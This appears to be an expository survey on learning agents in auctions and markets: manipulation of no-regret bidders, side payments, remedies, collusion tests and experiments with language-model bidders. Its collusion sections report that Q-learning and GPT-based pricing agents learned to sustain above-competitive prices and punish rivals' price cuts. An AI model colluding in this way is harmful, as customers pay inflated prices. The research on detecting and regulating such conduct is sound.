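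For the users, this is a second-price auction. The user who reports the higher value wins and pays roughly what the other reported. If Dan told his agent that the slot was worth $10, he would win against Carla but pay about $5 for something worth $4 to him. Honesty is his best choice whatever Carla reports, apart from a loss that becomes negligible over time.

No regret alone doesn't guarantee this result. Suppose two users both value the slot at $10. In each round their agents make the same bid, which is $0, $4.60, $6.40 or $7.30 equally often, and ties are broken at random. Each user gains an average of about $2.71 per round, and no fixed bid would have earned either of them more. The operator earns an average of about $4.58 instead of $10. Some no-regret learners can sustain this pattern, but mean-based learners can't settle into it.

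Mean-based learners may also never settle. *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions* (2021) shows that, when values are fixed, whether they settle depends on how many bidders have the highest value. With three or more, the agents almost surely reach an equilibrium. With two, they play an equilibrium in nearly all rounds, although their strategies may keep changing. With one, as when Ana faces Carla, they may not reach an equilibrium at all. Kolumbus and Nisan found that multiplicative weights did converge in simulations of this case, and they conjecture that it always will.

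The reversal doesn't extend to every first-price format. Kolumbus and Nisan also simulated an auction of two ad slots, where the lower slot gets half as many clicks as the upper one and each winner pays its own bid per click. Both users had the same value. In equilibrium, one user exaggerated as much as possible and the other reported 54% of its true value. The operator got 11% of the total value, compared with 31% under honest reports, and the users kept the rest. Each user would rather be the one who exaggerates, but both lose money if both exaggerate.

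### Two firms that understate their costs

Users can also gain by misleading their agents in settings other than auctions. In an example from Kolumbus and Nisan's companion paper, scaled here to whole units, two firms let agents decide how much to produce. The price in cents is 100 minus the total number of units, and each unit costs either firm 50 cents to make. If the agents are no-regret learners, their average play approaches the unique equilibrium for the costs they are given.

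| Costs reported to the agents | Units produced | Price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 (truth) | 16.7 and 16.7 | 66.7 cents | $2.78 | $2.78 |
| 37.5 and 50 | 25 and 12.5 | 62.5 cents | $3.13 | $1.56 |
| 40 and 40 | 20 and 20 | 60 cents | $2.00 | $2.00 |

If the first firm tells its agent that a unit costs only 37.5 cents, the agent produces too much. That alone would reduce the firm's profit, but the other agent responds by cutting its output, which more than makes up for the loss. The lie lets the firm act like a leader who commits to a high output before the other firm decides.

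The second firm has the same incentive. When both report 40 cents, neither can gain by changing its report, yet both earn less than if they had been honest. Their customers benefit from the lower price.

A user may have a reason to lie to their agent even when one of the agent's actions is best whatever the other agents do. Kolumbus and Nisan proved this for any two-player game where the user would do better by committing to a different action, provided that the user can misstate enough of their preferences.

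### When agents can pay each other

Users might also let their agents pay other agents to influence what those agents learn. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) studied agents whose payments to each other depend on the actions taken in each round. The users set the payment rules in advance and fund the payments themselves.

Take a second-price auction in which Ana, Ben and Carla value the slot at 10, 8 and 5. With truthful bids, Ana pays 8. Now suppose she gives her agent two rules:

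1. When it bids 10, it pays one cent to each other agent that bids 0.
2. When it bids anything else, it pays the other agents a very large sum.

The second rule makes 10 the best bid for Ana's agent whatever the others do. The other agents can't outbid it without losing money, so they learn to bid 0 and collect their cent. Ana's agent pays the large sum only while it is still learning. In the long run, Ana gains $9.98 per round, and the operator earns nothing.

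Kolumbus and colleagues proved that this works for any no-regret learners and any number of users, as long as one user has the highest value. Ben and Carla can't gain by offering payments of their own, and Ana can do better only by saving part of the two cents.

The first-price auction is not safe either, even though users there have no reason to lie about their values. Suppose Ana and Carla use mean-based learners, and Ana's agent pays Carla's agent $2.50 whenever Carla's agent bids 0. Competing is then worthwhile for Carla only if it earns her at least $2.50, so her agent never bids more than $2.50, and Ana's agent can lower its bids too. Kolumbus and colleagues' formulas give these averages per round.

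| | Ana's gain | Carla's gain | Operator's revenue | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Ana pays for bids of 0 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 9.1 |

The total value falls because Carla now wins about 18% of the rounds. With two users, both are better off in every equilibrium of the game with payments than they would be without payments, and the operator earns less revenue.

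The analysis assumes that users know one another's values and keep their payment rules fixed long enough for the agents to adapt. Real users may find it harder to choose the right payments. But some software already makes such payments. Kolumbus and colleagues cite blockchain trading bots, which pay to have their transactions carried out first. Learning algorithms designed to resist manipulation don't remove the problem, because the payments change which actions are really in an agent's interest.

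### Keeping the losing agent learning

Aggarwal and colleagues call an auction *strictly* incentive-compatible if a truthful bid is better than every other bid, whatever the other bidders do. The second-price auction does not meet this definition because many bids can be equally good. An operator can fix this by making sure that the losing agent's bids still matter.

One way to pass the test is to add some randomness. Suppose that in 2% of rounds, the operator picks Ana's or Carla's agent at random, draws a random price between $0 and $10, and sells the slot at that price if the agent's bid is at least as high. If Carla's agent bids $2.50 instead of $5, it misses every offer between those two prices, and it would have gained $1.25 on average from each. Such offers come in only one round in 400, but the missed gains add up, so the agent learns to bid $5.

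These random sales bring in about $3.13 on average, compared with $5 in a truthful second-price auction. Averaged over all rounds, they cost the operator less than 4 cents per round, while the underbidding cost it about $2.30.

Aggarwal and colleagues proved that in any strictly incentive-compatible auction, mean-based learners come to bid the values their users gave them. A user's lie then does not change how the other agents eventually bid, so users gain almost nothing by lying in the long run. Adding a small amount of randomness makes any truthful auction strictly incentive-compatible.

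Agents learn faster when the auction is more random, but the operator then loses more once they have learned. If the operator must keep the same auction rule throughout, its total loss over T rounds, compared with truthful second-price auctions, grows at least in proportion to T^(3/4). It can reduce this to about √T by starting with a strictly incentive-compatible auction and later switching to the ordinary second-price auction. Over 10,000 rounds, the losses would be 1,000 and 100, before constant factors. The operator must fix the time of the switch in advance, because agents could otherwise try to influence the timing with their bids. After the switch, the losing agent again gets almost no feedback, but by then it has learned to bid its true value and has no reason to change.

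### Agents that don't hold on to the past

Another remedy is to change the learning algorithm. Braverman and colleagues showed that when users' values vary from round to round, a buyer can gain by misreporting its values to any mean-based learner, even in a first-price auction. Kumar, Schneider and Sivan (2024), in *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, found a simple algorithm that largely removes this incentive.

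For each possible bid, the agent tracks how likely it is to bid at least that much. After each round, it learns the lowest bid that would have won. It then becomes slightly more likely to bid at least that amount and slightly less likely to bid more.

A closely related mean-based algorithm makes the same adjustments but differs when a probability reaches its limit. Suppose the probability of bidding $8 or more has fallen to zero, and the next 1,000 rounds would lower it further. The mean-based algorithm adds up those reductions, and later increases must cancel them before it bids $8 or more again. Kumar and colleagues' version keeps the probability at zero and can raise it as soon as conditions change. It therefore retains much less of the past for a seller or user to exploit.

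With this algorithm, a user's total gain from lying over T rounds grows no faster than √T, so the average gain per round goes to zero, even if rivals adapt their bids to the agent's past actions. The user gives up little by choosing it, since no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T against such rivals. However, the guarantee covers only first-price auctions in which the platform reveals the lowest winning bid, and an operator usually can't dictate which algorithm its customers use.

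### Letting the operator bid for everyone

The operator could also ask users for their values instead of using separate learning agents. The revelation principle may seem to support this. An auction together with its agents is itself a mechanism, so a direct mechanism with honest reports can achieve any outcome that users can reach in equilibrium by lying to their agents.

But the principle doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In one equilibrium of the second-price auction, Dan exaggerates and takes the slot from Carla. A direct mechanism that reproduced this equilibrium would accept Dan's honest report of $4, pass an exaggerated value to his agent, and still give him the slot for about $2.50.

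The operator does better by discarding the agents and applying the second-price rule directly to the users' reports. Carla then wins from the first round and pays $4. Mean-based learners in a first-price auction approach the same result if they settle, but only after many rounds.

In exchange, users must trust the operator with their values. When Ana's own agent bids for her in a first-price auction, the operator sees bids of about $5 and can't tell that she would pay $10. If she reports $10 directly, the operator could set a minimum price of $9.99 the next day. The operator would have to commit not to use her report this way.

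The operator also can't tell whether a report comes from a person or a program. Kolumbus and Nisan expect other companies to offer better agents if a platform's own agent doesn't serve advertisers well. If Carla lets a program report for her and it experiments with different values, the direct mechanism becomes a second-price auction with a learning bidder, and her agent may again get stuck below $5.

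## When do learning agents collude, and can the rules prevent it?

In Kolumbus and Nisan's second-price auctions, the losing agent never learned to raise its bids, so the winner paid too little, although nobody had planned this. When learning agents sell goods, prices can instead stay above the competitive level.

Agents that can exchange messages may agree on a price. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) mentions an experiment by Andon Labs in which language models colluded this way. Agents that can't communicate may still learn to punish price cuts, so that each does best by keeping its price high. High prices can also arise without any threat of punishment, when the agents' learning rules never lead them to a lower price that would earn more.

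*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) points out that competition law mostly targets explicit agreements. The paper reserves the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments. Other researchers use it for any prices above the competitive level that algorithms learn to charge on their own. Customers pay too much in both cases, but banning messages between agents wouldn't stop them from using threats to keep prices high, and even a ban on threats would miss high prices that don't depend on them.

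### A market with two sellers

Calvano and colleagues and several later teams used the same simulated market. Two firms make similar products at a cost of $1 per unit, and in each round they set prices p₁ and p₂ at the same time. With 100 potential customers, firm 1 sells this many units:

100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

A lower price attracts the rival's customers and also some people who would otherwise buy nothing.

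| Prices | Firm 1 sells | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | 47 | $22 | $22 |
| Both charge $1.92 | 37 | $34 | $34 |
| Firm 1 charges $1.66, firm 2 charges $1.92 | 62 | $41 | $20 |

If both firms charge $1.47, neither can gain by changing its price alone, so this is the competitive equilibrium. At $1.92 each, together they earn as much as a monopolist would. Firm 1 could then earn $7 more by cutting its price to $1.66, but only until firm 2 responds. If both firms charge $1.47 from then on, firm 1 earns $12 less in every later round than it did before the cut.

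### How Q-learning agents came to punish price cuts

A Q-learning agent keeps a table of estimates of the present and future profit from each possible action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. After each round, it adjusts its estimate for the action it took towards the profit it earned plus the discounted value of the new situation.

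Calvano and colleagues gave each firm an agent of this kind with 15 possible prices. The situation was the pair of prices from the previous round, so each agent's table had 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The agents knew nothing about demand and couldn't communicate. They began by pricing at random and experimented less over time. A session ended once neither agent's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. The experimenters ran 1,000 sessions for each of many combinations of learning speed and experimentation.

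They measured the result by the *profit gain*,

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit per firm, π_N the competitive profit and π_M the monopoly profit. Competitive firms have a Δ of 0 and perfect colluders a Δ of 1. The agents reached between 70% and 90%. At 85%, a typical value, each firm earns about $32 per round instead of $22.

To find out what kept prices high, the experimenters took agents that had finished learning and forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The rival lowered its price in the next round, and both prices then returned to their old levels, mostly within five to seven rounds. For example, when both agents had been charging $1.78, the rival dropped to about $1.54 whatever the size of the forced cut. In more than 95% of cases, the cut was unprofitable for the agent that made it.

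Two variations of the experiment support the view that the agents had learned to use the threat of punishment. Agents with no memory of past prices, which can't punish anyone, made only modest extra profits. When agents put much less weight on the future, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%, and up to 12 of those 16 points could come from the coarse price grid. Adding competitors reduced collusion less than it might among people. The profit gain was still 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

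However, in a typical setting the agents needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take more than a year and a half at one price change per minute. Prices started to rise much earlier than that. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) cites studies of real markets that link pricing algorithms to higher margins at German petrol stations, and shared rental-pricing software to higher rents in the United States. Those studies can't show whether the algorithms learned threats, and landlords who share a pricing program may coordinate through it directly.

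### Language-model pricing agents

Language models can set prices without a long training period. Fish and colleagues placed pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent received the prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 rounds, plus any plans it had written for itself. The researchers told each agent to maximize long-run profit, but didn't mention cooperation or retaliation, or that its rival was a program.

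The experimenters compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other encouraged riskier experiments and noted that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. Agents given the first version also answered, when asked, that lower prices sell more, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain their higher prices.

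Agents with the first version also wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether such plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set its price again. This raised prices by about 4 cents, while sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered them by about the same amount. Each replacement also erased the agent's other notes, but that alone can't explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects.

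The evidence that these agents punish price cuts is weaker than for Q-learning. It comes from correlations in ordinary play, not from tests that force an agent to cut its price. With the first version of the instructions, when a rival's price was $1 lower in one round, the agent's own price was about 10 cents lower in the next. With the second version, the difference was only 2 cents.

In the August 2026 revision of their paper, Fish and colleagues report that their results also hold for GPT-5.2 and that they found similar behavior in first-price auctions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that patient GPT-5-mini agents raised prices by 57%, compared with 22% for DeepSeek-R1. Short-sighted GPT-5-mini agents lowered them by 29%. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one did little to deter collusion, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also found that mixing models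 doesn't reliably disrupt it.

In the *Fragility* experiments, a simple instruction to avoid collusion lowered prices to between $1.03 and $1.05, close to cost and below the competitive equilibrium. Instructions can therefore have a large effect on prices, but firms control them, and a firm has little reason to add a sentence that removes nearly all its profit. To regulate instructions, an authority would also have to recognise the harmful ones, and neither set of instructions in Fish and colleagues' experiment looks like an invitation to collude. A well-meaning merchant can't rely on asking the model either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not.

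### First-price or second-price?

An auction operator has more control than an authority that watches a market, because the operator chooses the format and what bidders see. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated first-price and second-price auctions between two Q-learning bidders who each value the item at $1 and bid in steps of 5 cents. In equilibrium, both bid 95 cents in either format. After a million auctions, the bidders in the second-price auction bid 95 cents, but those in the first-price auction bid only 24 cents on average.

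These agents kept one estimate per bid and no record of their rival's behavior, so they couldn't learn to punish. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several explanations for the low bids and found that the main one is how the agents return to matching bids after one of them experiments. Suppose both bid 20 cents and split the wins, each earning an average of 40 cents per auction.

1. One agent tries 25 cents, wins every time, and earns 75 cents.
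2. The other agent now earns nothing, so its estimate for 20 cents falls and it tries other bids.
3. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid and learns to win by just one step. It stays near 25 cents, and the two agents are likely to meet again at a low bid.
4. In a second-price auction, the winner's payment doesn't depend on its own bid. Nothing holds that bid down, so on average the agents meet at a higher one.

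When the winning bid was revealed after each auction, first-price bids rose to the competitive level. Suppose the agents have moved from a shared bid of 30 cents to one of 40. Each now earns 30 cents on average instead of 35. An agent that updates only its estimate for the bid it just used still has the old, higher estimate for 30 cents, so it eventually tries that bid again. If it knows that the rival bid 40, it can work out that a bid of 30 would have lost, and its estimate for that bid falls sharply. Google began giving bidders the minimum winning bid in 2019, when it moved its display-ad auctions to the first-price format.

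In the pricing market, by contrast, algorithms can punish a rival because they see its past prices. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that collusion depends strongly on what the algorithms base their prices on, and favors limits on the data they may use. There is therefore good support for disclosure as a remedy when bidders don't react to their rivals' past moves, but it could make threats easier to carry out when they do.

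### When the ranking of formats reverses

The second-price auction's advantage depends on which algorithm the agents use. With Kolumbus and Nisan's multiplicative-weights agents, whose users had unequal values, the first-price auction did better. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced Banchio and Skrzypacz's low bids but found that other Q-learning settings could remove them. The low bids also disappeared when a Q-learning agent bid against a different common algorithm, such as EXP3.

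Low revenue isn't proof of collusion either. Advertisers often pay a specialist firm to bid for them and judge the firm by return on investment, (v − p)/p, where v is the value of an ad slot and p is its price. A slot worth $10 returns 100% at a price of $5 but 25% at $8. Bichler and colleagues computed equilibria for bidders who maximize this ratio and found that, when there is little competition, the first-price auction earns less than the second-price auction even though nobody colludes.

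Many advertising systems also manage a budget through *pacing*, which scales bids up or down so that the money lasts for the whole campaign. Rawat (2026), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, simulated Q-learning, two more sophisticated learning algorithms and two pacing systems while varying many other features of the auction at the same time.

| Bidding software | Format with higher revenue |
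|---|---|
| Q-learning, fixed values | no clear difference |
| Q-learning, varying values | second-price, slightly |
| More sophisticated learners | second-price |
| Budget pacing | first-price |

The first row conflicts with Banchio and Skrzypacz's finding, which seems specific to their set-up. An operator who mistakes pacing software's low bids for collusion and switches to a second-price auction would lose revenue.

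In Rawat's simulations, the number of bidders affected revenue more than the auction format did. Having many bidders instead of few raised revenue by roughly 11% to 29% of the average, depending on the experiment, though when budgets were limited, budget size mattered most. An operator can therefore remedy low revenue more dependably by attracting bidders than by changing the format. Rawat measured revenue but not the agents' strategies, so the simulations can't show which low bids came from coordination.

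### No regret is not enough

Some learning algorithms can't sustain high prices against each other. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) ran multiplicative weights and a similar no-regret algorithm in Calvano and colleagues' market, and prices settled at the competitive level. But they proved that the no-regret property alone doesn't explain this.

In a simpler market, production costs nothing and a customer must buy from one of two firms. If firm 1 charges p₁ and firm 2 charges p₂, the customer chooses firm 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(p₁ − p₂)), and the competitive price is $2. If both firms charge $10 in ten rounds out of eleven and $100 in the eleventh, each earns an average of half the price, or 10/11 × 5 + 1/11 × 50 = $9.09 per round. If one firm switched to a fixed price while the other kept to this pattern, its best price would be about $95.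 It would win almost every customer in the $100 rounds but almost none in the others, for an average of $8.59. Neither firm therefore has any regret, although both always charge at least five times the competitive price. Nisan and Zerah proved that patterns like this exist at arbitrarily high prices.

The firms do have swap regret. Whenever a firm charged $10, a price of $8 would have earned it $7.05 instead of $5.

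### Learners that avoid dominated actions

Nisan and Zerah's condition is weaker than having no swap regret, but it still rules out this pattern. A learner is *domination-avoiding* if it almost never plays an action that a single other action has almost always beaten. Formally, an action a is *δ-dominated* at round t if a single other action a′ has beaten it in all but at most δt of the rounds so far. A learner is domination-avoiding if for every ε > 0 there is some δ > 0 such that, over a long enough time and whatever the others do, it plays δ-dominated actions in at most a fraction ε of rounds on average.

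In the example, $95 beats $100 in every round. A seller who charges $95 wins nearly all the customers when the rival charges $100, and loses slightly fewer when the rival charges $10. Two domination-avoiding learners therefore stop charging $100. After that, $8 beats $10 in almost every round, so they stop charging $10 too.

The general theorem applies this elimination repeatedly. Each pass removes every action that some other remaining action beats against everything the rivals might still do, until no more can be removed. If all participants in a finite game are domination-avoiding, the share of rounds in which they play any of the removed actions goes to zero. The theorem therefore guarantees little in games where elimination removes few actions. In the two-seller market with equal costs, elimination removes every price more than two grid steps from the competitive price. With steps of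 5 cents, the agents end up pricing between $1.37 and $1.57.

All mean-based learners and all no-swap-regret learners are domination-avoiding, though Deng and colleagues showed that no algorithm is both mean-based and no-swap-regret. Multiplicative weights with a falling learning rate is also domination-avoiding, although it isn't mean-based.

A domination-avoiding agent can use a separate learner for each recent pair of prices and still satisfy the condition, so memory alone doesn't explain why Q-learning agents can collude. Q-learning agents also count future profits, so they can learn that a price cut leads to a price war and keep their price high. A domination-avoiding agent must abandon that high price if a lower one would have earned more in each round taken alone.

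Nisan and Zerah regard this as the main limitation of their result, because a sufficiently clever agent will look ahead. Language models instructed to maximize long-run profit may well do so, and firms earn more with agents that do. The guarantee also fails if only one firm uses a suitable learner. If firm 2 fixes its price at $1.55, firm 1's best reply is $1.51. Firm 1 then earns about $26 and firm 2 about $23, both more than the competitive $22, even though firm 2 has made no threat and firm 1 has only responded to its market.

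### Requirements that an authority can test

Firms won't choose such learners for their customers' sake, so someone would have to require them. Hartline argues that a good requirement should let sellers use information and optimize, be something each seller can meet on its own with a reasonable amount of computation, and be testable without access to source code. He proposes requiring that a seller's swap regret go to zero.

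This requirement detects learned threats because it holds the rival's prices fixed. A firm that charges $1.92 every round against a rival doing the same has a regret of about $7 per round, because it would have earned that much more by charging $1.66. It can't defend itself by saying that a price cut would have started a price war. Smaller price increases are harder to detect. In the example above, firm 2's fixed price of $1.55 leaves it with a regret of only about 37 cents per round.

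*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) describes a statistical test for a version of this measure. With high probability, the test should pass a seller whose true regret is below a chosen threshold and fail a seller whose data imply regret of at least twice that threshold. The original test required sellers to give every possible price some chance of being used, so they had to regularly charge prices they knew to be bad. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) relaxes this requirement, but sellers must still record the probabilities they used to draw their prices.

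The refined test can miss high prices if the authority knows little about the seller's costs. In the two-seller market, $1.92 is the monopoly price for a firm whose product costs $1, but it would be an ordinary best reply for a firm whose product costs $1.53. An authority that can't rule out the higher cost can't tell whether a seller charging $1.92 is setting the monopoly price or an ordinary best reply.

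Other proposals need different information. *Strategy Graphs* examines what an authority could learn from the pricing policy itself. Collusion should be easier to detect from the policy than from past prices. A Q-learning agent's policy is a table of responses, but a language model has no such table to inspect. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) simulates a regulator that charges sellers for expected damages. The penalties were largest while prices stayed high and shrank as prices returned towards the competitive level. A real regulator would have to estimate that level, which the experimenters know in a simulation.

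In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) cite new laws in California and New York and a bill in the US Senate as attempts to suppress even implicit communication between algorithms. They argue that a complete ban would also prohibit good learners. Their example is an agent with three actions, which pay ½, −1 and 0 in the first 500 rounds and −1, 1 and 0 in the next 500.

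No fixed action earns more than 0 in total. An agent without swap regret must play the first action throughout the first half, which earns it 250. In the second half, it can keep playing that action for at most 250 rounds before replacing the first action with the third throughout would have earned it more. It must then play the second action for the remaining 250 or more rounds. Its total is at least 250. The agent profits from information in the pattern of play, although nobody sent it a message.

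Hartline and colleagues prove that the same can happen between two learning agents in some games. They concede that their worst case may not be representative, and in the two-seller market suitable learners settle at competitive prices. Their theorem is therefore an argument against a blanket ban, but it doesn't rule out narrower limits on what pricing agents may see. They favor testing algorithms on data from actual use, legally protecting those that pass, and more closely scrutinizing vendors that serve several competitors.

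Of the available ways to prevent collusion, a requirement on the algorithm has the strongest theoretical support, but the evidence so far comes from proofs and simulations. Language-model agents may also be hard to test in time. Fish and colleagues' agents reached high prices within 300 rounds, while a statistical test needs enough rounds to distinguish a seller's regret from chance. A user can also change an agent's behavior at any point by rewriting a sentence of its instructions.

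## Do language-model agents behave as the theory predicts?

In a strategy-proof auction, an agent can bid well from the first round, because bidding its user's true value is best whatever the other bidders do. In experiments, several recent language models bid truthfully when the rules are given in standard wording. This should be easy for them, since their training text almost certainly contains explanations of the second-price auction, which is strategy-proof. Older and smaller models often don't bid truthfully, and even a strong model can fail when the same rules are worded differently.

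### Sealed bids

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested five models in kinds of auction that economists had already run with people. Three agents using the same model bid against each other. In the basic version, each agent received a private value between $0 and $49 and was told to maximize its expected profit. The table shows the average distance between the actual and the theoretical bids, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. The theoretical bid is two-thirds of the value in a first-price auction and the full value in a second-price auction.

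| Bidders | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 54.9% |

GPT-4o made at least 270 bids in each format, and the other models made about 90. The human figures are rough because Shah and colleagues reconstructed them from summary statistics in published experiments.

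People, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash all bid much closer to the theory's predictions in the second-price auction, where nobody has to guess what rivals will do. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, matched the predictions almost exactly in both formats. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, made large errors in both.

People and models tend to err in opposite directions. In the main human experiment on second-price auctions, 67% of bids were above the bidder's value and 6% were below. Among model bids that missed the value by more than 2%, 81% of GPT-4o's and all of Gemini 2.0 Flash's were too low. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the exception and mostly overbid.

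Underbidding costs the user fairly little. Suppose a user values a slot at $30 and the two rival agents bid truthfully, with values spread evenly between $0 and $49. A truthful bid gains the user $3.75 on average. A bid of $25 gains $3.47, because underbidding changes the result only when the higher rival bid is between $25 and $30. The operator can lose more, because if all three agents bid $5 too low, the user who values the slot most still wins but pays $5 less.

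To explain the low bids, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, examined the short plans that agents wrote before bidding. The most common plan in the second-price auction was to bid just under the value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if the winner pays its own bid. Across about 3,700 plans under each payment rule, GPT-4o used this approach almost regardless of the rule.

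| The winner pays | Equilibrium bid, as a share of value | GPT-4o's average bid | Plans to bid below value |
|---|---|---|---|
| its own bid | 67% | 82% | 66% |
| the second-highest bid | 100% | 88% | 68% |
| the third-highest bid | 200% | 88% | 60% |

Practice didn't help either. When Shah and colleagues ran repeated sealed-bid auctions and showed the agents the earlier results, they found no meaningful learning.

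### Why a rising price should be easier

In an *ascending clock auction*, the price starts at zero and rises in small steps. At each step, every bidder either stays or leaves for good. The last remaining bidder wins and pays the price at which the runner-up left. If every agent stays until the price reaches its user's value, the outcome is the same as in a second-price auction with truthful bids. However, people make fewer mistakes in the clock auction.

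In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed an explanation. He defined a stricter condition, *obvious strategy-proofness*. A mechanism meets it if, at any point where an agent could first depart from truthful play, the worst result of continuing truthfully is at least as good as the best result of departing.

Suppose Ben values the slot at $8 and the clock price is $5. If his agent stays and plans to leave at $8, the worst it can do is gain nothing. Leaving now also gains nothing, so staying can't be a mistake. At $8, staying can't gain more than leaving, so the agent should leave.

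A sealed bid fails the test because the worst result of bidding $8 is a gain of zero, while the best result of bidding $12 is a gain of $8, which happens if the rivals bid nothing. The truthful bid of $8 would gain just as much in that case, but to see that bidding $12 is never better, an agent has to compare the two bids separately for each possible rival bid. With the clock, the agent doesn't need to make this comparison.

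### What the clock changed

Zhu and colleagues tested the idea on four models from 2024 and early 2025, chosen because they understood the task but still made mistakes. Three agents with whole-dollar values from $0 to $49 took part in either a second-price auction or a clock auction. In the clock auction, the price rose by 50 cents at a time, and agents couldn't see when others left. The table gives the average difference between bid and value, based on 150 sealed bids per model and the prices at which agents left the clock auction.

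| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

These averages make Claude 3.5 Haiku look more accurate than it was, because overbids and underbids cancel out. Its sealed bids were typically about $2 too high or too low. The clock auction also reduced the spread of errors and largely eliminated the misses of $10 or $20 seen in the sealed auctions.

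Shah and colleagues found the same advantage in auctions where the users' values were related. With a clock that hid exits, GPT-4o's average error fell from 10.7% to 0.5% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 8.0% to 1.3%, though the Gemini figure is based on only 46 bids. GPT-5-mini produced no clock data because it wrote out the best strategy and then failed to go through the price steps in any run. This is a practical drawback of clocks for software agents. With 50-cent steps, an agent with a value of $34 has to give about 68 correctly formatted answers, while a sealed auction needs one number.

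Obviousness may not explain the improvement. In a 2022 experiment with people, Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch tested the features of a clock auction separately. Seeing the price rise and learning when others left both improved bidding, but deciding step by step had no significant additional effect. The models in Zhu and colleagues' experiment improved without learning when others left, and without needing to state the rule they were following. Claude 3.5 Haiku left an average of 27 cents from the value when its plan said to stay while the price was below the value, and 43 cents from it when the plan didn't say this.

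Describing a sealed auction as a clock auction, without running it as one, is less reliable. Shah and colleagues told agents to treat their bid as the price at which they would automatically leave the auction. GPT-4o's error fell from 11.8% to 6.2% and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 8.1% to 7.1%, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 5.0% to 9.3%.

The closing rule also affects when agents bid. In simulated eBay-style auctions with a fixed closing time, GPT-4o agents placed the decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions. Under a rule that extended the auction after a late bid, they did so in 2 of 30. People also bid late more often on eBay, which had a fixed closing time, than in Amazon's early auctions, which didn't.

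### What the wording changed

An operator that must use sealed bids can still change how it explains them. Zhu and colleagues tried twenty prompt variations on the same four models. The table shows the average size of the bidding error, whether the bid was too high or too low.

| Change to the prompt | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Lay out what happens on winning and on losing | $3.20 | $1.29 |
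| Explain that the bid decides who wins, not what the winner pays | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| Stress that all bidders are rational and know it | $3.16 | $2.13 |
| Ask the agent to consider the worst case for each bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Ask the agent what the others will bid | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| Tell the agent to avoid risk | $3.20 | $4.71 |

The first two changes give the agents a fact about the rules that makes truthful bidding safe. Asking them to reason more doesn't replace that fact. Asking about the others' bids draws the agents' attention to something that doesn't change their best bid in a strategy-proof auction, and they bid even lower in response.

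The evidence for the two helpful explanations is moderately strong. Both improved bids in all four models, and Zhu and colleagues had listed both among their primary comparisons. But neither effect is significant at the 5% level after correcting for all twenty comparisons.

Operators should judge a prompt by the bids it produces, because an agent's written plan is a poor guide to whether the prompt worked. After the second explanation, the bids improved even though none of the 600 plans repeated the fact it contained. With the worst-case prompt, the share of plans that discussed worst cases rose from 2% to 43%, but the bids hardly changed.

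### Matching without payments

Schools and hospitals usually can't sell their places, so they match applicants by preferences and priorities. Each applicant cares only about their own place, so the impossibility theorem for voting doesn't apply, and some matching rules are strategy-proof for applicants.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each need a place at one of three schools with one place each.

| User | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
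|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Y | X | Z |
| Ben | X | Y | Z |
| Carla | X | Y | Z |

School X gives priority to Ana, then Carla, then Ben. School Y gives priority to Ben, then Ana, then Carla.

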